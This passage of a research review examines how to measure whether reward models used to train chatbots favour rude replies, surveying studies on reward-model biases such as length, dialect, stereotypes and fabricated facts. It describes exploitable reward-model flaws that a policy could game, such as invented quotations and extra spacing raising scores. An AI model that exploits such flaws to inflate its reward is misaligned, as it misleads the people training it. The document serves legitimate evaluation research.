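A larger sample makes the win rate more precise, but only the average reward margin reflects how much each score changes. Wang and colleagues define the "bias strength" of a reward model towards an attribute A, which can be any describable feature of a response, as:

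R(A) = average of [r(response with A) − r(response without A)]

If A is "contains disrespectful words", this is the average reward margin, taken first over the pairs for each prompt and then over prompts, so that a prompt with many pairs doesn't count more than the others.

Wang and colleagues call an attribute a bias only if R(A) is above 0 and a separate judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the response with the attribute less than half the time. The second condition checks that the attribute makes responses worse, which Jiang and colleagues had to assume for "the hell". Wang and colleagues use the method to search for unknown biases automatically. Because the search tests many attributes, they apply the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests and is stricter than Holm's.

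An average also makes unintended edits easier to deal with. Wang and colleagues had three language models from different companies rewrite the responses, so that no single model's habits would explain the result. Reber and colleagues rewrite each response twice, for example to make it rude and then polite again, and compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites contain the rewriter's accidental changes, which cancel out on average. They may not cancel out in any particular pair, so they can still affect the win rate.

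The two measures can rank reward models in opposite orders. Here are ten invented pairs scored by each of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the rude version wins | 2, by 3.0 each | 6, by 0.2 each |
| Pairs the rude version loses | 8, by 0.5 each | 4, by 1.5 each |
| Rude win rate | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average reward margin | +0.20 | −0.48 |

Model A looks better than Model B on the win rate and worse on the average margin. It usually penalises rudeness a little, but in two pairs it rewards rudeness heavily. Model B scores the rude version slightly higher in more than half the pairs, but its penalties for rudeness are much larger than its rewards. Neither number describes either model well, which is a good reason to publish both along with the individual margins.

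Average margins are also hard to compare between models because reward models use different scales. If we multiplied all of a model's scores by ten, it would still rank every pair of responses the same way, so its rude win rate wouldn't change, but its average margin would be ten times as large. In theory the Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale, since a difference of 1 should always mean a preference of about 73%, but reward models can be overconfident or underconfident to different degrees, and some developers train them with other methods.

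So the margins need rescaling, and a natural unit is the typical gap between two ordinary responses to the same prompt. Suppose one reward model has an average margin of −0.5 and typically separates ordinary responses by 0.8 points, while another has an average margin of −1.5 and typically separates them by 6. The second model's penalty is three times as large in raw points, but it is only 0.25 of that model's typical gap, compared with about 0.63 for the first model. The second model's penalty would therefore change fewer choices between responses.

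### Reward Auditor

Dividing by the standard deviation of the changes themselves is another way to remove the scale. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, do this in a general test of whether an edit makes a reward model less reliable. They start from pairs in which one response is known to be better. The reward model's "confidence" in a pair is the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the better response. The test then has four steps:

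1. Edit the prompts or responses, and calculate the drop in confidence for each pair.
2. Divide the average drop by its standard error to get a t-statistic.
3. Reverse the sign of each drop at random and recalculate the t-statistic. Repeat this B times. If the edit has no systematic effect, a drop is as likely as a rise of the same size, so the reversed data are just as plausible as the real data.
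4. Count the repetitions, c, in which the t-statistic is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1).

This is a paired permutation test. It doesn't require the changes to follow a bell curve, which is useful because Zang and colleagues found that they often don't.

The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, a version of Cohen's d. Unlike the p-value, it doesn't look stronger just because there are more pairs. A reward model fails only if the p-value is below the threshold and the effect size is above a tolerance the user chooses.

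Zang and colleagues tested 26 models with ten edits, none of which involved rudeness. Five edits changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or a random web link. The other five changed the responses, for example by swapping in synonyms, adding length or translating them. That makes 260 tests, so about 13 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance if no edit had any effect. The researchers therefore include a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results, whereas Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one. This is reasonable for a broad search, where a few false alarms do little harm.

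On the chat questions of the benchmark RM-Bench, edits to responses generally did more harm than edits to prompts. Zang and colleagues' results mark 15 of the 26 models as having a significant drop on both kinds of edit, seven only on edits to responses, and four on neither. Their text, however, gives the number that failed on both as 21.

LlamaOB and LlamaSW were among the 26, and each had significant drops on six of the ten edits. LlamaOB's effect size was 0.74 for translation, the largest of any model for that edit, and 0.53 for a random web link after the prompt. LlamaSW's largest effect sizes were about 0.44, for synonyms and translation.

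Zang and colleagues also tested whether these weaknesses carry over to training. They used each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models to train one policy model on clean data and another on edited data. GPT-5 then compared the two policy models' answers. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the policy model trained on edited data did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two extremes probably made the correlation stronger than it would be across all 26. Because GPT-5 was instructed to ignore style and tone, the experiment couldn't have detected a policy model that had become ruder.

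Reward Auditor uses ten edits that shouldn't make a reward model less confident in the better response, so it counts a drop in confidence as a fault. A version for rudeness would instead add an insult to the better response and count a clear drop in score as a good result, because the insult should lower the score.

The other change is to test the reward margins directly instead of the confidence. Suppose adding an insult to the better response always lowers its reward by one point. If that response leads by 6 points, confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.993. If it leads by half a point, confidence falls from 0.62 to 0.38. The margin changes by one point in both cases, but the second drop in confidence is more than 50 times as large because confidence, like the flip rate, also depends on the competing response. The sign-reversal test works on reward margins without any other modification.

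## What else could explain a preference for the rude version

Even if we tested enough pairs to be almost certain that a reward model prefers "What the hell do you mean?" to "What do you mean?", we wouldn't know why. The rude reply is longer and less usual for a chatbot, the user has just asked something harmful or sensitive, and every pair in the direct test uses the same two words, "the hell". Any of these could raise or lower the rude reply's win rate.

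### How the search led to "the hell"

During their search, Jiang and colleagues found the problem in v2's and LlamaOB's scores for the dog-fight reply before they collected the 110 pairs. They picked the pairs by the phrase and not by the scores, so the selection didn't favour pairs in which the rude version won. The rates are therefore reasonable estimates for this phrase.

These results are weaker evidence about rudeness in general. Suppose a reward model penalises 19 rude phrases and rewards one. A team that follows up the one failure it noticed will test the rewarded phrase, and testing it on more examples won't remove that bias. A follow-up on the "irresponsible gambler" edit, which both Llama-based models penalised, might have produced much lower rates of preference for the rude version.

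This can't explain everything, because pythia's scores played no part in the choice of phrase and pythia still had the highest rate.

Another selection effect probably works in the opposite direction, because GPT-4o made only the favoured replies ruder. Some of these replies score higher partly because their exact wording happens to suit the reward model, and almost any edit removes some of that advantage. This would tend to lower the rude versions' win rates on the three small models used in the main experiments. A new test could avoid both effects by fixing its list of phrases before scoring anything and choosing replies without looking at their scores.

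### One phrase, probably a rare one

"The hell" is common in English and probably appeared many times in the text used to train the language models underneath these reward models. It is probably much rarer in the chatbot replies that people compare for preference data. If so, the preference data barely constrains the phrase's effect on the score, and that effect could be accidental.

All 110 pairs use the same phrase, so an accidental effect of that phrase can push most of the scores the same way and produce a rate like pythia's 0.75 or LlamaSW's 0.15. If each pair used a different phrase, accidental effects might give a rate near 0.5. Adding more pairs with the same phrase would only measure its accidental effect more precisely.

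Testing other rude phrases would help to settle this. If twenty of them all had rates close to 0.75, pythia would probably have a general preference for rudeness. If the rates ran from 0.2 to 0.9, we could infer little about the others from the result for "the hell". Another useful test would be a phrase that is just as unusual but courteous, as in "What, kind sir, do you mean?" If that raised pythia's scores about as often as "the hell" does, unfamiliarity would be a better explanation than rudeness.

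### Harmful questions and evasive replies

A reward model that has learned to favour refusals might score the rude version higher because it expresses disapproval. When someone asks about betting on dog fights, "What do you mean?" could come from a person who is willing to help once the request is clear, whereas "What the hell do you mean?" sounds shocked.

If this is right, the rude version should mostly stop winning on harmless questions. A reply that disapproves without being rude, such as "What do you mean? That's wrong," should also do at least as well as the one with "the hell".

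The evidence so far is mixed. v2's higher scores for both disrespectful edits of the dog-fight reply fit the disapproval explanation, but LlamaOB's penalty for "irresponsible gambler" doesn't, since that phrase expresses disapproval more clearly than "the hell" does. v2's rude win rate also isn't clearly higher than v1's, though we might expect it to be if v2 had learned from the harmless part of HH-RLHF to reward harsh replies to harmful questions.

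The original replies are also poor. "What do you mean?" gives the user no help, so an expletive can't make it much worse, and a reward model might penalise the same rudeness more heavily in a useful answer. We could test this by adding the same rude words to good and bad replies to the same question. "You idiot" would suit this test better than "the hell", because it fits almost anywhere and remains an insult, whereas "soak the hell out of it" is hardly disrespectful.

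### Two extra words

A reward model that favours longer responses could prefer the rude version for its length. The control is a neutral phrase that adds as many words, such as "What do you mean by that?" If pythia also preferred this version to the original in three pairs out of four, its rate would be very weak evidence about how it treats rudeness. If LlamaOB and LlamaSW favoured longer responses, their rates would understate their penalty for rudeness, because the extra words would offset part of it.

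Small edits can also move scores for no good reason. In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of edit to the prompts and responses in RewardBench, and checked how often ten reward models still picked the better response. LlamaSW was one of the ten. These are some of its results:

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Adding a random Twitter handle | 92% | 90% |
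| Adding a random web link | 92% | 89% |
| Adding empty statements such as "and true is true", five in a row | 92% | 85% |
| Paraphrasing | 91% | 75% |

The Twitter handle is probably the closest of these to a two-word insertion, and it changed LlamaSW's accuracy by only two percentage points. But when Wu and colleagues added the handle, another model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, went from picking the right response 71% of the time to 80%. Because the handle is meaningless, that improvement is hard to explain except as an accident of how the model scores text.

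These figures understate how much individual scores move. Wu and colleagues made most of the edits to both responses, so if an edit lowers both scores by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Accuracy also stays the same if as many rankings change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Wu and colleagues found that some edits changed the scores drastically but hardly affected accuracy.

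So reWordBench gives only an indirect idea of the noise in the direct test, where just one version gets the edit. To measure that noise directly, one could add neutral phrases to the same 110 replies and calculate the spread of the resulting margins.

If the margins of LlamaSW, the best model, follow a bell curve, its rude win rate of 0.15 means that its average penalty is about 1.04 standard deviations. On the same assumption, LlamaOB's average penalty is about 0.52 standard deviations, and pythia's average bonus is about 0.67. LlamaSW could therefore subtract the same amount for "the hell" every time and still produce 16 or 17 rude wins, solely because the edit's other effects vary from pair to pair.

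### What GPT-4o may have changed besides tone

Jiang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o called for a negative change to the response's meaning and didn't rule out changes unrelated to tone.

The paper describes the edits as insertions of "the hell" but doesn't print the 110 pairs, so some may contain other changes. An easy check would be to delete "the hell" from each rude version and see whether the result matches the original exactly.

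That check doesn't work for kinds of rudeness that affect a whole response, such as a contemptuous tone. For these we need a full rewrite, with the accidental changes that it brings. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, is a way to cancel them out. Here is how it would work on a polite answer about a wine stain, with invented scores:

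1. The original is "Blot it, then soke it in cold watr." The reward model scores it 0.7.
2. A language model gets the instruction to make the answer rude and change nothing else. It writes "Blot it, you idiot, then soak it in cold water," correcting the spelling without being asked. The score is 0.9.
3. The language model then makes the rude version polite, again with the instruction to change nothing else. It writes "Blot it, then soak it in cold water." The score is 1.4.
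4. Subtracting the polite rewrite's score from the rude rewrite's gives 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5.

If we had made only the rude rewrite, we would have compared its score of 0.9 with the original's 0.7 and recorded that the rude version won. The insult lowered the score by 0.5, but the corrected spelling raised it by 0.7. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them isolates the effect of the insult.

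If the original is rude, the order is reversed. The first rewrite is polite and the second is rude, but we still subtract the polite score from the rude one. RATE then averages the differences:

- effect for polite originals = average of [r(rude rewrite) − r(that rewrite made polite again)]
- effect for rude originals = average of [r(polite rewrite made rude again) − r(polite rewrite)]
- overall effect = average of the two, weighted by the number of originals of each kind

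The first two can differ, because making a polite answer rude isn't necessarily the reverse of making a rude answer polite. Jiang and colleagues' pairs all start from a reply without "the hell", so their result is closest to the first.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. One is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The other is that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute, so a typo lowers the score by the same amount in a rude answer as in a polite one.

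The first assumption is doubtful for rudeness. A language model might shorten answers whenever it makes them rude and add apologies whenever it makes them polite. Rewriting twice wouldn't remove these changes, since they differ between the two versions. The polite rewrite might also be more courteous than the neutral original, turning "What do you mean?" into "Could you please explain what you mean?" RATE would then measure the difference in reward between rude and extra polite phrasing.

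### Tests of RATE

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they already knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel.

One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to start with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. A single rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE correctly gives zero. Across the dataset, the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages got worse as the team added more typos, but RATE's stayed close to zero.

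A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of a review's length. RATE's estimate again stayed close to zero, even in data selected so that long reviews were mostly positive. Estimates from single rewrites drifted slightly from zero, and simple averages were far off.

On real reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known preference for long responses may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. The developers of LlamaOB, one of the models tested, had tried to reduce its preference for length, but RATE suggests that they achieved less than simple averages imply.

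That slightly weakens the length explanation for "the hell" but doesn't rule it out, because lengthening a full answer is a different edit from adding two words to a four-word reply.

None of these experiments measured rudeness, although Reber and colleagues' plain-language summary mentions politeness as something developers might want to reward. They also had trouble rewriting replies that ask questions, the kind in the 110 pairs, because GPT-4o often answered the question instead. In one example from HH-RLHF, the original reply asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When told to make the reply more positive, GPT-4o explained what Task Rabbit is, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. A second rewrite wouldn't turn that explanation back into a question, so inserting a fixed phrase is safer than RATE for short evasive replies.

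### How often people prefer the rude version

Even a perfectly clean pair doesn't tell us which version ought to win. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the polite version is always better, which makes 0 the ideal rude win rate. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, instead compare each reward model with people's choices on the same pairs. They use two measures:

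- skew = the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the edited version
- miscalibration = the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of human judges disagree

The rude win rate is a measure of skew, meaning how often a reward model prefers the version edited to be rude. Ideally, the model would prefer the rude version as often as humans do, whatever that rate is, so that its miscalibration, the gap between the two rates, would be 0.

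The study covered length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness, but not rudeness. For each feature, the researchers wrote or collected 100 questions, used RATE to produce pairs of answers with more and less of the feature, and had three people judge each pair. They then tested four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data.

The reward models preferred the answer with list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly preferred the lists too, and miscalibration was only about 15%, the lowest of the five features. The models preferred longer answers less often, in 60.1% of pairs, but disagreed with people more. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% across the five features.

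The results on flattering agreement show why both measures are necessary. The reward models preferred the flattering answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs.

The same could happen with rudeness. If s is the model's rude win rate and h is the human rate, miscalibration must lie between |s − h| and the smaller of s + h and 2 − s − h. If people preferred the version with "the hell" in 5% of the 110 pairs, Pythia's miscalibration would be between 0.70 and 0.80, and LlamaSW's between 0.10 and 0.20. If people preferred it in 15% of pairs, LlamaSW's rate would match theirs exactly, but its miscalibration could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.30.

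Nobody knows how often people would prefer the rude version in these pairs. Pythia's rate of 0.75 is higher than any plausible human rate, but LlamaSW's 0.15 is close enough to plausible human rates that we can't say how much of it is error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, people had chosen it just 54.4% of the time, but the trained models disagreed with people on most of the jargon pairs. A small imbalance in the training data may produce a much stronger preference, although other features that go with jargon could have contributed.

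### A better test

A better test would use about 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with an evasive reply and a good reply to each. For a harmful question, the good reply would be a clear refusal that gives a reason. Researchers would then insert fixed phrases into every reply. For the evasive reply "What do you mean?", the versions could look like this:

| Kind of phrase | Example | What it tests |
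|---|---|---|
| Expletive | What the hell do you mean? | The original finding |
| Insult | What do you mean, you idiot? | Direct abuse of the user |
| Dismissal | What do you mean? Go away. | Rudeness without an insult or expletive |
| Sarcasm | What do you mean, clever clogs? | Rudeness in friendly words |
| Neutral filler | What do you mean by that? | The effect of extra words |
| Rare but courteous phrase | What, kind sir, do you mean? | The effect of unfamiliar words |
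| Disapproval | What do you mean? That's wrong. | Firmness without rudeness |

Every version adds two words. Reward models process text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words, so the added phrases should also have the same number of tokens where possible. The disapproving version makes sense only for the harmful questions.

Each kind needs about ten different phrases, so that no single phrase determines the result. With two replies to each of the 200 questions, that comes to about 26,000 scores per reward model, nearly all for short texts.

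The researchers should mainly compare the rude version with the neutral filler rather than with the original. Both of these versions are edited, as in RATE, and they have the same length. The researchers should report how often the rude version wins and its average margin, separately for harmful and harmless questions and for good and evasive replies. If the rude version wins only on harmful questions, and the disapproving version wins there too, the reward model is probably responding to disapproval.

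Uncertainty estimates should come from resampling the phrases as well as the questions. Otherwise the intervals will apply only to the particular phrases tested.

People should judge at least 100 of the rude–filler pairs for each of the four kinds of rudeness, with half of the pairs drawn from harmful questions. Each pair should have three judges, who can call a tie. That makes at least 1,200 judgements. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid a dollar per judgement on most of their features, so at that rate 1,200 judgements would cost about $1,200 before any platform fees.

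## Other controlled tests of tone and socially undesirable answers

Researchers have already run parts of that test in experiments on other subjects. They have added fixed phrases to replies, scored slurs and expletives one word at a time, swapped a single pronoun, and translated replies into another dialect. Several of these experiments included LlamaOB or LlamaSW, so some of the results help to interpret those models' rude win rates, although none of the experiments was designed to measure rudeness.

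### An automatic search for biases

Jiang and colleagues found the "the hell" problem by chance. Wang and colleagues searched for such problems systematically by having language models guess what a reward model might wrongly prefer. They applied this search to Skywork-V2-8B, the successor to LlamaSW.

They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging, medical advice and requests for help with unethical behaviour. Language models then generated questions on each topic, and six open chatbots answered them. For each topic, the search worked like this:

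1. A language model saw several answers to the same question with their rewards, and proposed features that might explain the differences. Wang and colleagues secretly reversed the rewards, so the model was looking for what the "bad" answers had in common when these were really the high scorers.
2. Another language model rewrote answers to add each feature, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scored both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which was better.
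3. The search kept the features that the reward model liked most and the judge liked least. A language model suggested variations on them, which went back to step 2.
4. After five rounds, the researchers checked the surviving features on new questions, with three rewriters.

The variations in step 3 can end up far from the first guess. On questions about politics, one sampled answer contained a typo, so the search began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward. It then tried repeated words, then extra spacing, and ended with "triple spaces between words". In the final test, tripling the spaces raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, although the judge preferred the tripled version in only 2% of pairs.

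The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the topics, and ten passed the final test for both the reward model and the judge. They included invented quotations from officials and false claims to learn continuously from conversations. None involved insults, expletives or a hostile tone.

The absence of rudeness from the final list doesn't mean Skywork-V2-8B penalises it, because the search may never have tested it. Step 1 can only propose features that some of the sampled answers contain, and six ordinary chatbots presumably wrote very few insults. When Wang and colleagues tested the search by planting known biases in a reward model, it found them best when a fair share of the answers had the feature and a fair share didn't. Variations could still have led to rudeness, as they did to triple spaces, but the rewriter's default instructions were to preserve "the style and tone of the response",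 which is hard to do while adding an insult. Rudeness would also be missing from the list if the search had tried an insult and the reward model had penalised it.

A feature can be tested directly, without the search. The researchers suspected that Skywork-V2-8B favoured made-up facts, so they wrote that feature themselves and went straight to the rewriting. Adding specific false details about an event that never happened raised the score by about 2.5 points, while the judge preferred the false version in 16% of pairs. The same method would test a recent reward model for rudeness if the feature were changed to "insults the user" and the rewriter were allowed to change the tone.

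### Friendly phrases and longer refusals

In the test closest to tone, ending answers to Python questions with "Hope this helps!" raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by about 0.9 points with each of the three rewriters. The judge had no preference, so Wang and colleagues don't count this as a bias. The test is much like the one with "the hell", since it adds a few fixed words that change the manner of a reply and not its content, but here the words are courteous instead of rude.

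However, Skywork-V2-8B doesn't reward friendliness in general. On a broad mix of prompts, adding exclamation marks lowered the score by 1.0 points on average, adding emojis lowered it by 2.2, and opening with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly" lowered it by about 0.5. If friendly features can raise or lower the score, rude ones might too.

Several of the confirmed biases involved adding a sentence to replies that were often short refusals. When users wanted someone to confirm a conspiracy theory, Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to replies that suggested speaking to a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. The suggestion raised scores by an average of 2.5 to 3.2 points, but the judge preferred replies with it in only 17% to 26% of pairs. Someone who asked whether Tupac is hiding in Cuba could find the suggestion condescending, so this bias is the closest of the ten to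 disrespect. But the wording is kind, and Wang and colleagues don't report why the judge usually preferred replies without it.

The replies in the direct test were also short and evasive, so these results make it a little more plausible that some reward models score such replies higher when almost anything is added. But adding a whole sentence can raise the score more than adding two words.

The effect of a change can also vary by topic. Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, and the average effect was positive on 13 and negative on seven, ranging from +2.4 points on conspiracy theories to −3.7 on workplace emails. So a reward model that scores "the hell" higher after harmful questions might well penalise it on other topics.

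The measured effect also depends on which model rewrites the answers. In answers about ideas for TikTok videos, replacing short, punchy lines with long paragraphs raised the score by 6.4 points when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, but by only 0.3 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. GPT-4o wrote all the edits in the direct test. Relying on one model probably matters little for a two-word insertion, but it could matter a lot for sarcasm or contempt, which different language models would express differently.

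The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also a language model and may have its own preferences about tone. Wang and colleagues print some of their pairs so that readers can check that the edits made the replies worse, but none of these pairs includes an openly rude reply. We therefore can't tell from their results how reliably the judge would choose a neutral answer over a sarcastic or angry one. Anyone using it to judge rude pairs should first compare its choices with people's.

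### Slurs and expletives as one-word answers

Insults are easier to study one word at a time, because researchers can score every word in a reward model's vocabulary. Christian and colleagues did this for ten reward models, including LlamaSW, using the question about the greatest thing ever. Models based on Llama 3 have about 128,000 vocabulary entries, and those based on Gemma, Google's family of open language models, have about 256,000.

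Two of the ten models, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, come from the same developer but give their lowest scores to very different answers. The Gemma-based model ranks slurs and an expletive near the bottom. The expletive scored −9.3, nearly three standard deviations below the average vocabulary entry. The 22 lowest-scoring answers listed for the Llama-based model are mostly fragments of computer code, such as ".assertFalse", and include no expletives. It may still give expletives low scores, since 22 entries are a tiny part of its vocabulary.

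Both models also gave very low scores to words for groups of people. "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score on the Llama-based model's list. On the Gemma-based model, "blacks" scored −9.25, almost the same as the expletive. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words are overrepresented in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data, and that the reward models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

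The penalty seems to go well beyond what people would choose. On the website EloEverything, where users pick which of two things they rank higher, "Black people" ranked around 200th out of more than 7,000 items. The reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The site's users aren't a representative sample, but a gap that large is hard to explain by sampling alone.

An insult could get a low score for the same reason, even if the reward model had learned nothing about treating users with respect. A test could compare "You idiot" with a harmless mention of the word, such as "'Idiot' comes from a Greek word for a private person." If both lowered the score by a similar amount, the model would probably be reacting to the word rather than the disrespect.

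The wording of the question changes which words score well. When Christian and colleagues asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words tended to score higher than positive ones. Many words scored low on both questions, so one ranking wasn't simply the reverse of the other.

On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, eight of the ten models also distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking labellers which response is better, rather than which is worse, may contribute to this. If this holds for whole replies, a reward model might separate a warm reply from a neutral one quite well but hardly separate a curt reply from an abusive one. The rude win rate wouldn't detect this, because it only compares each rude reply with its original.

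Reward models also tended to give common words higher scores. For "the greatest thing ever", this was statistically significant in eight of the ten models, and in five after accounting for how positive the words were. This slightly weakens the idea that pythia scored "the hell" higher because the phrase is unusual in chatbot replies. But pythia wasn't one of the ten, and results for single words may not apply to phrases within sentences.

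Reward models built on the same language model also ranked words slightly more alike, even after the analysis allowed for their benchmark ranks, though similarity in benchmark rank explained far more of the agreement. LlamaOB and LlamaSW are both built on Llama models, so part of their penalty for "the hell" could come from those underlying models.

### Harmful, immoral and stereotyped answers

One-word answers are very different from ordinary replies. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) used longer texts. They turned five existing datasets about social behaviour into pairs, scored the pairs with 27 models, and analysed five of the models in depth, including LlamaSW.

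The table shows how often the models preferred the first text in each pair. The figures in the last two rows were converted from the log-odds that Ghazaryan and Dönmez report.

| Dataset | First text | Second text | LlamaSW | Range for the five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gretel (safety) | Safe response | Unsafe response | 92% | 84–92% |
| Moral Stories | Action that follows a social norm | Action that breaks it | 91% | 88–95% |
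| ETHICS | Acceptable action, excuse or claim | Unacceptable one | 72% | 70–75% |
| StereoSet | Sentence that goes against a stereotype | Sentence that fits it | 49% | 45–59% |
| Winogender | Sentence with a female pronoun | Same sentence with a male pronoun | 27% | 27–65% |

The first three datasets have right answers, and the models usually picked them. But an unsafe response can be polite, so LlamaSW's 92% on safety doesn't show that it penalises rudeness.

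Some of the errors have little to do with values. One part of ETHICS contains pairs of situations, one more pleasant than the other. The five models chose the more pleasant one in 42% to 59% of the easier pairs when the prompt gave no criterion, and in 69% to 79% when it specified a pleasant situation.

LlamaSW's 49% on StereoSet is close to even because opposite preferences nearly cancelled out. It preferred the stereotype in about 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations, but the anti-stereotype in about 57% of the pairs about race and 60% of those about religion. Opposite preferences could also have cancelled out in v1's even split on "the hell". *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025), a study of the opinions that reward models favour on controversial topics, found that the models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

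StereoSet also includes irrelevant sentences, which show whether a reward model avoids stereotypes even when the alternative is irrelevant. LlamaSW preferred a relevant stereotype to an irrelevant sentence in 87% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly among the five models, preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56%. LlamaOB, from the larger group of 27, also did not prefer the relevant stereotype.

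InternLM2-7B's preference depended on the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly told it to continue the text, it chose the relevant sentence about as often as LlamaSW had. A similar comparison would be useful for rudeness, between an answer that is rude but relevant and one that is irrelevant. If someone asked about a wine stain, a reward model might score "Cats sleep for most of the day" above "Blot it, you idiot, then soak it in cold water." If it always penalised insults, it would score perfectly on the rude win rate, even though it penalised them so heavily that it preferred an irrelevant answer to a useful one.

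Winogender is the closest of the five datasets to the direct test, because its sentences come in pairs that differ only in gender. Neither version is the right answer, so any consistent preference is a bias. LlamaSW preferred the male version in 73% of pairs. Two other models preferred the female version, in 60% and 65% of pairs, and the remaining two had no clear preference.

These reward models are all highly ranked and their training data partly overlaps, yet the same one-word change raises the score in some and lowers it in others. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the preference is largely an accident of each training run. Similar accidents could also explain some of the variation between models on "the hell".

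LlamaSW's preference for male pronouns fell from 73% to about 61% when the prompt included an explicit instruction to complete the text. Across the five models, the instruction changed the preferred version in 9% to 32% of pairs. The win rate for rude versions could plausibly shift by as much if researchers presented the same conversations in a different format, so they should test more than one format.

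Benchmark rankings can't replace these tests, because we don't know whether a model's ranking predicts how it scores rude phrasing. Among 24 models with published RewardBench scores, higher scores correlated with better average accuracy on the three datasets that have right answers (rank correlation 0.80), but had almost no correlation with the size of the gender bias on Winogender (−0.09).

### Informal wording and disrespect

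"The hell" is informal as well as disrespectful. A reward model that scores standard, formal English higher might penalise the phrase for its informality alone. In that case, the low rude win rates of LlamaOB and LlamaSW would be weaker evidence that these models penalise disrespect.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reward models react to the variety of English in a reply. It compares how 17 reward models treat African American Language and White Mainstream English, often called standard American English. African American Language is a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. People who don't speak it often perceive it as offensive, though it isn't inherently rude or even informal.

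Mire and colleagues translated 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench into African American Language, using fixed rules for grammar and pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In earlier studies, speakers of the dialect found that the rules usually produced acceptable grammar and preserved the meaning, but they rated the results as only moderately natural.

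All 17 reward models picked the better response less often after translation from White Mainstream English into African American Language, by an average of four percentage points. Twelve of the drops were statistically significant by McNemar's test with the Holm correction. LlamaOB's accuracy fell by five points, from 88%. In one example, a user asked where to have a sick dog put down. LlamaOB scored a sympathetic reply higher than a refusal when the replies were in White Mainstream English, but scored the refusal higher when they were in African American Language.

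The models also generally gave the translated replies lower scores, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. LlamaOB's was 0.68. On the bell-curve assumption from the previous section, its average penalty for "the hell" was about 0.52 standard deviations. The two LlamaOB figures aren't strictly comparable, because the translation changes words throughout a reply and "the hell" adds only two. Still, LlamaOB has a consistent penalty of roughly the same size for the translated replies, which contain no added disrespect.

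Some of that penalty may come from the unnatural translations. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 human-written texts in African American Language, mostly tweets, along with human translations into White Mainstream English. Six models significantly preferred White Mainstream English, nine preferred African American Language, and two had no clear preference. LlamaOB was one of the six, with a smaller effect size of 0.25. But these texts had no prompts and don't look much like chatbot replies, so it's hard to say which result is the better guide.

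All 17 models preferred a reply in White Mainstream English even when the prompt had been translated into African American Language. Reward models might likewise penalise an informal reply even when the user writes informally.

To separate informality from disrespect, we need replies that have one without the other. Here are four answers to the wine-stain question, with invented scores:

| | Respectful | Disrespectful |
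|---|---|---|
| Formal | "Blot the stain, then soak the shirt in cold water." (1.4) | "Blot the stain, as any competent adult would know, then soak the shirt in cold water." (1.3) |
| Informal | "Just blot it, mate, then chuck it in cold water." (0.8) | "Just blot it, dumbass, then chuck it in cold water." (0.7) |

The effect of disrespect is the average difference between the columns:

[(1.3 − 1.4) + (0.7 − 0.8)] / 2 = −0.1

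The effect of informality is the average difference between the rows:

[(0.8 − 1.4) + (0.7 − 1.3)] / 2 = −0.6

Most of the 0.7 drop in score between the formal, respectful answer and the informal, disrespectful one would come from casual wording such as "just" and "chuck". The insult would lower the score only slightly. If we compared only these two answers, we might wrongly conclude that the reward model strongly penalises rudeness.

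## Politeness in preference data and in reward scores

In the controlled tests, researchers chose or edited the texts they compared. Another approach is to take existing responses, measure how polite each one is, and check whether the politer ones win more often or score higher. This covers far more text than 110 pairs and can include rudeness that chatbots produced on their own. However, it only reveals associations, because researchers don't change a response's politeness while keeping everything else the same.

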